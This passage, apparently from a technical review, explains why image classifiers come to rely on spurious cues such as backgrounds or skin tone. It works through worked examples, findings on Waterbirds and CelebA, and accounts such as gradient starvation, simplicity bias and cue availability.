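A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop in one group because each group counts towards the average in proportion to its share of the test. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of it, so if accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%, the average would fall by only 1.2 points. When Sagawa and colleagues added the strong penalty to ordinary training, average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, which a developer might accept, but worst-group accuracy fell by 39 points.

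The same weighting explains why a network can seem to fail suddenly in a new place. Gowda and colleagues' ordinary network scored 62.6% on a test with equal numbers of usual and unusual backgrounds for each kind of bird. If the groups had the same shares as in the Waterbirds training set, the same network would average about 88%, because the birds it does badly on would be rarer.

Averages over many classes also hide differences, since a background can matter a great deal for one animal and hardly at all for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that they tend to have trouble with the same classes. Across classes, the correlation between two models' gaps averaged 0.69. A developer who knows which classes one model relies on surroundings most to recognise therefore has a good idea of which ones to check in another.

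## Why training settles on the easier cue

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps, so a cue's influence depends on how much and how quickly it reduces the error. Even a model with only two cues can show how an unreliable cue can outweigh a more reliable one.

### A model with a true feature and a shortcut

Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. The total is called the logit, and its sign gives the predicted label. Suppose the label *y* is 1 or −1. The true feature always equals *y*. The shortcut is 3 or −3, and its sign matches *y* in 90% of the examples. An example's margin *m* is *y* times the logit, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and each example pushes on the weights with a strength of

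1 / (1 + e^*m*)

This strength is 0.5 when all the weights are zero, and it approaches 0 as the model becomes confidently right.

With a learning rate (step size) of 1, the first step raises the true feature's weight from 0 to 0.5 and the shortcut's weight to 0.5 × 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2. Since the shortcut has a size of 3, it adds 3.6 to the logit, while the true feature adds 0.5. The shortcut's size counts twice because it multiplies both the change in the weight and the weight itself. The margin is 4.1 for bias-aligned examples and −3.1 for bias-conflicting ones, so the model misclassifies every bias-conflicting example.

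After that step, each bias-aligned example pushes with a strength of only 0.02, and each bias-conflicting example with 0.96. Bias-conflicting examples are a tenth of the data but now supply most of the push, which lowers the shortcut's weight and raises the true feature's. The table shows how the contributions to the logit develop with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | From the true feature | From the shortcut | Margin on bias-conflicting examples |
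| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 1.75 | −1.26 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 9.9 |

After about 100 steps, the model classifies everything correctly. The shortcut's contribution settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, while the true feature's contribution keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps. With unlimited training, the weights approach the proportions of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In this model, that classifier has a weight of 1 on the true feature and 0 on the shortcut.

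Real photographs also contain details that occur in no other picture, which a network can use to memorise them. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of them bias-conflicting, and each has 90 unique specks with values of 1 or −1. The size of a solution is the sum of its squared weights. A solution that uses only the true feature needs a size of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. If the shortcut's values are three times as large as the true feature's, a weight of 1/3 on the shortcut gives the 90 bias-aligned examples the same margin and adds only 1/9 to the size. The other ten then have a margin of −1, and raising each to 1 through its specks adds 4/90 per example. The total is about 0.56, compared with 1 for the true feature alone.

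The smallest solution mixes all three and has a sum of 0.32. The shortcut contributes 0.50 to the logit, the true feature contributes 0.32, and the specks contribute the rest. This classifier gets every training example right, but it gets a new bias-conflicting example wrong because the specks are unfamiliar and the margin is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. More training would not help, because training approaches this solution the longer it runs.

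### Statistical and geometric skews

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied the same two-cue model without the specks. It found two reasons why training produces shortcuts even when the true feature is perfectly reliable and easy to learn.

One cause is a statistical skew, in which early training steps build up the shortcut and later steps are too weak to remove it quickly. For a closely related loss, the shortcut's contribution relative to the true feature's provably shrinks only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, and more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly linked to the label. In the two-cue model, the remaining weight does no harm as long as the shortcut keeps its usual size. But after 1,000 steps, a misleading shortcut four times that size would still change the answer.

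To test this on neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every image, one in which the shortcut matched the label and one in which it conflicted. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Repeating an image adds no information and leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but the networks trained with the repeats were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut. This happened with handwritten digits and with small photographs of objects from CIFAR-10, to which the researchers had added a coloured line.

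The other cause, a geometric skew, affects the max-margin classifier itself. Fitting more real images takes larger weights, perhaps because a larger set contains more difficult examples. The few bias-conflicting images therefore need smaller weights than the whole training set does. A classifier can keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the majority and the true features for the exceptions. Let *A* be the size of the weights needed to fit all the images by their true features, and *B* the size needed for the bias-conflicting ones alone. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight *w* in the max-margin classifier satisfies

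1 − 2√(*B*/*A*) ≤ *w* ≤ *A*/*B* − 1

If *A* and *B* are equal, *w* cannot be positive. The lower bound guarantees some reliance on the shortcut only if *B* is less than a quarter of *A*. Nagarajan and colleagues measured the growth in weights on digits and CIFAR-10 but did not explain it.

They also found a failure in which the cue had no visible link to the label. They tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 20%. They traced the drop to a link between the label and a subtle difference between the colour channels. They doubt that a single mechanism explains every shortcut.

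### Large models that memorise the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested the role of memorisation on images by varying model size. They trained ResNets of different widths on CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias attribute. For Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. They weighted the images so that every group counted equally.

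| Dataset and model | Training error, worst group | Test error, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks wide enough to fit everything | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit everything | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew. Without weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group, so size does not create the shortcut. Increasing size makes weighting ineffective, because a larger model can fit the rare images by memorising them instead of learning the true feature.

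In simulated data, larger models had higher worst-group error only when bias-aligned examples were a large majority and the shortcut was a clearer signal than the true feature. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models favour the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. If the true feature is noisy, a model that relies on it must memorise some examples in every group, while a model that relies on a clear shortcut must memorise only the exceptions. If so, discarding bias-aligned images until all groups are the same size should help. On CelebA, this left 3.4% of the training data, and a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. A small network trained on all the data with weighting had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an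 average error of 11.3%.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that even a model that is not large can come to rely on a shortcut. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. One input, the true feature, always predicted the label. Another was a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model relied on the shortcut and used the noise to fit the training examples where the shortcut was wrong. After 50,000 passes through the data, it was 100% accurate in training but less than 40% accurate on a test in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

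Their result also counts against the idea that models memorise as few examples as possible, because the true feature alone would have fitted every example with no memorisation. The size of the weights explains the outcome better, since a shortcut of size 10 needs only a small weight. The example with the specks has the same explanation.

As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that decrease until an example reaches a certain margin and increase beyond it. A model that relies on the shortcut gives bias-aligned examples larger margins than bias-conflicting ones, so a loss that favours equal margins discourages this reliance. They prove that in their linear model, with fewer inputs than examples, only the true feature can give every example the same margin. They also report that these losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without using shortcut labels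 in training.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term gradient starvation for cases in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In the two-cue model, this happens once the shortcut has made the model confident about the bias-aligned examples, which are 90% of the data. These examples then push with a strength of 0.02 instead of 0.5, so they hardly affect the true feature's weight any more. Bias-conflicting examples eventually restore the push. The equal-cue face experiment had no such examples, so little pushed a network to learn a second cue.

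Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this into a theorem. Let *s*₁ be the strength of the stronger of two features, and *z*₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Starvation means that

d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0

so strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. Their proof covers two labels and two weakly coupled features, in networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines how reliable a feature is with how easy it is to extract.

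The remedy, called spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits, (λ/2)‖*ŷ*‖², where *ŷ* contains the logits and λ sets the penalty's strength. The model can then no longer reduce its loss by becoming ever more confident based on one feature.

On a two-class version of the coloured digits, the remedy raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% in a test where the colours were mostly misleading. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. When the researchers showed the networks only the misleading colours, both the ordinary and the decoupled network scored 9.4%. So the decoupled network had also learned colour, but it had learned enough about shape to outweigh colour.

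This is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape matched the label in 75% of the training images and colour in 80% to 90%. Relying mostly on colour was therefore the better choice for those data. The researchers also tuned the methods on the test set.

The CelebA result is more relevant to photographs, because hair colour determines the label there. The researchers used a variant that pulls the logits towards a chosen value, with separate settings for each hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, and average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Pulling logits towards fixed values also makes margins more equal, so the improvement fits the explanation of Puli and colleagues equally well.

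### Extreme simplicity bias

The cues in the two-cue model are equally simple and differ only in size and reliability. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies cues that differ in complexity, defined as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels as well as the cue allows. If all positive examples have high values of a feature and all negative ones have low values, the boundary needs one piece. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, it needs four.

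Researchers trained networks on data with one simple cue and many complex, five-band cues. Each cue alone predicted the label perfectly. To see which cues a network used, they shuffled the values of one kind between test examples. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex cues had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex cues. Networks trained without the simple cue learned the complex ones easily.

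They also made images with a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. One of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

In another experiment, a simple cue was right 95% of the time and several more complex, seven-band cues were always right. Six networks still used only the simple cue and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They fitted 98% to nearly 100% of the training examples, more than the simple cue alone could explain, so they must have memorised many of the examples where that cue was wrong. Neither combining several separately trained networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

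These datasets are artificial, and it is unclear how to apply the definition to photographs, because nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a kitchen or a woman's face. Morwani, Batra and colleagues make a similar criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), attributing the reliance on partly synthetic images to the lack of a general definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The cue-complexity measurements on the sprites were another attempt to measure simplicity, but did not include faces.

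### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is the probability that it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by changing a cue's size or by passing it through extra layers of random calculations that a network had to undo.

They then measured shortcut bias, defined as

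bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

where reliance is how closely the answers follow the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the core (true) feature. The subtraction matters because an optimal classifier would also make some use of a shortcut if neither cue were perfect. When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. A sufficiently available shortcut won even if it was less predictive.

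The researchers controlled availability by varying how many pixels each shape covered in simple images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, a ResNet-18 relied on the circle too much, even when it predicted the label less well than the square did. Backgrounds may become shortcuts for the same reason, since they usually cover more pixels than the object.

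The researchers tested this idea on Waterbirds, using training sets in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on new images rose when the background matched the bird and fell when it didn't. Both changes were much larger than for an optimal classifier. The same happened in CelebA when the label was whether annotators had called a person attractive and the other cue was whether the person was smiling.

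The networks relied on the background more than its predictivity can explain, but this alone does not show that the background was more available, so the researchers changed its availability directly. They enlarged the bird, removed up to eight of the nine squares in a 3 × 3 grid around it, or turned the background grey. Each change made networks better at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. Removing parts of the background is the cleaner test, because enlarging a bird also makes its own features easier to see.

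In their theory for networks with one hidden layer, a network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the cue's size and Φ(*μ*) is its predictivity, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would outweigh a true feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut were more than about 24% larger. But the proof uses several approximations and shows only which cue the network prefers, not how strongly.

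The theory also predicts that linear networks have no such preference, which seems to contradict the two-cue model. The difference probably comes from the loss. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error, which is smallest when each logit equals its label. In the two-cue model, the true feature alone achieves this, however large the shortcut is. Logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so the size of a cue affects both the early steps of training and, if the model can memorise, the final solution.

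### Depth, architecture and pretraining

Hermann and colleagues found that shortcut bias grew as they added layers to a fully connected network. *DeNetDM* (Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect by rank, roughly the number of independent directions a network needs to represent an attribute. In this theory, the chance that an attribute of rank *r* survives to layer *d* is proportional to *r*^(−*d*), so high-rank attributes disappear faster. If colour has a lower rank than a digit's shape, deeper networks should favour colour.

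The researchers tested this on coloured digits with networks of three, four and five layers. In untrained networks, the digit became harder to read from the internal activity with each added layer, and did so faster than the colour. Early in training, the gap between the two was larger in the five-layer network than in the three-layer one. This agrees with the theory, but a network may not use all the information that can be read from its activity. The range of depths was also small, and the researchers assumed that digits have the higher rank.

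A network's type, as well as its depth, affects how much it relies on the easier cue. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* compared three types of network on four datasets of digits, clothing and objects, with a white 4 × 4 patch in a different place for each class of image. When the patches were missing, accuracy dropped most for vision transformers, less for fully connected networks and least for convolutional networks.

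This ranking may apply only to shortcuts that depend on position. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes the location of a patch a less convenient cue. The network can recognise a cue such as skin tone or a green background anywhere in the picture, so the ranking could be different for those cues. The study left naturally occurring shortcuts to future work.

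Shortcut learning is spread across a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed and clean data, layer by layer. Early layers mostly encoded the shortcut, while later ones mostly lost information about the true feature. The balance between these effects varied with the dataset and the architecture, which may help explain why a remedy that works on one benchmark does little on another.

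Pretraining seems to reduce the preference for the easier cue without removing it. Hermann and colleagues repeated their background edits with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only its last layer. The network still relied more on the bird as the background became less available. The researchers consider pretraining beneficial, but their pretrained network was also larger than the ResNet-18 they compared it with, and they trained it differently.

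### Theory from 2025 and 2026

A network can come to rely on a shortcut without memorising its training examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that receives new examples at every step, so it cannot benefit from memorising old ones. Each example is a list of values that are 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and neither predicts it alone. The third value is a shortcut that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

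They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. This produces large margins on bias-aligned examples, which then slow learning of the true rule, much as in gradient starvation. If the share of exceptions shrinks as the examples get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones, even with about as much training as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the rule, while a separate group of neurons keeps the shortcut.

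The number of examples used in each training step may also matter. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* predicts that training favours shortcuts when each step uses the whole dataset, and the true feature when each step uses a small random batch. In its experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it. The theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues. Its prediction does not necessarily conflict with the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, which requires very large batches.

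The idea that noisier training reduces shortcut use is harder to reconcile with the learning-rate results in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. Higher learning rates normally make training noisier, as smaller batches do, so they should also reduce shortcut use, but the study found that they increased it.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its error on data like the training data, so some reliance can improve ordinary test results.

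### What the accounts predict for skin tone and scenes

In all of these accounts, a model learns a shortcut only if the cue helps it fit the training set. They do not predict a skin-tone shortcut in a gender classifier trained on equal numbers of men and women of every race, so they do not explain the errors on Black women that remained after training on FairFace. Their predictions differ when race is correlated with gender, or a place with an action.

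| Account | Skin tone, with gender as the target | Scenes, with the action as the target | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Networks rely on it more when skin fills more of the picture | Networks rely on the scene more when the person is smaller | Supported for birds; untested for skin tone and actions |
| Extreme simplicity bias | If skin tone is the simplest cue, networks ignore the others | If the scene is the simplest cue, networks ignore the person's movement | Existing results count against the extreme form |
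| Gradient starvation | Penalising large logits makes networks learn more about gender | The same penalty makes networks learn more about the action | Supported for hair colour; untested for both |
| Memorisation | In large networks, discarding bias-aligned faces works better than reweighting | The same holds for pictures of actions in their usual places | Supported for hair colour and birds; untested for both |
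| Statistical skew | Repeating bias-aligned faces increases the use of race | Repeating pictures of actions in their usual places increases the use of the scene | Supported for digits and small photographs; untested for both |

If skin tone is the simpler cue, the results on UTKFace do not fit extreme simplicity bias, because the ordinarily trained network relied only partly on race. But gender may have been the simpler cue for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Measuring the complexity of both cues in that network would help decide between these explanations.

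For video, the test with a moving person and a frozen one is similar evidence, because the ordinarily trained network had not ignored movement.

The memorisation account cannot explain failures on the original BAR dataset, because the training set has no exceptions to memorise. Availability and gradient starvation could both apply there. A researcher could tell them apart by blurring the scenery in half of the training photographs. If starvation matters, a network should learn more about the person from the blurred photographs and then do better on unblurred photographs of actions in unusual places. Availability alone predicts only that the network will use the scenery less where it is blurred.
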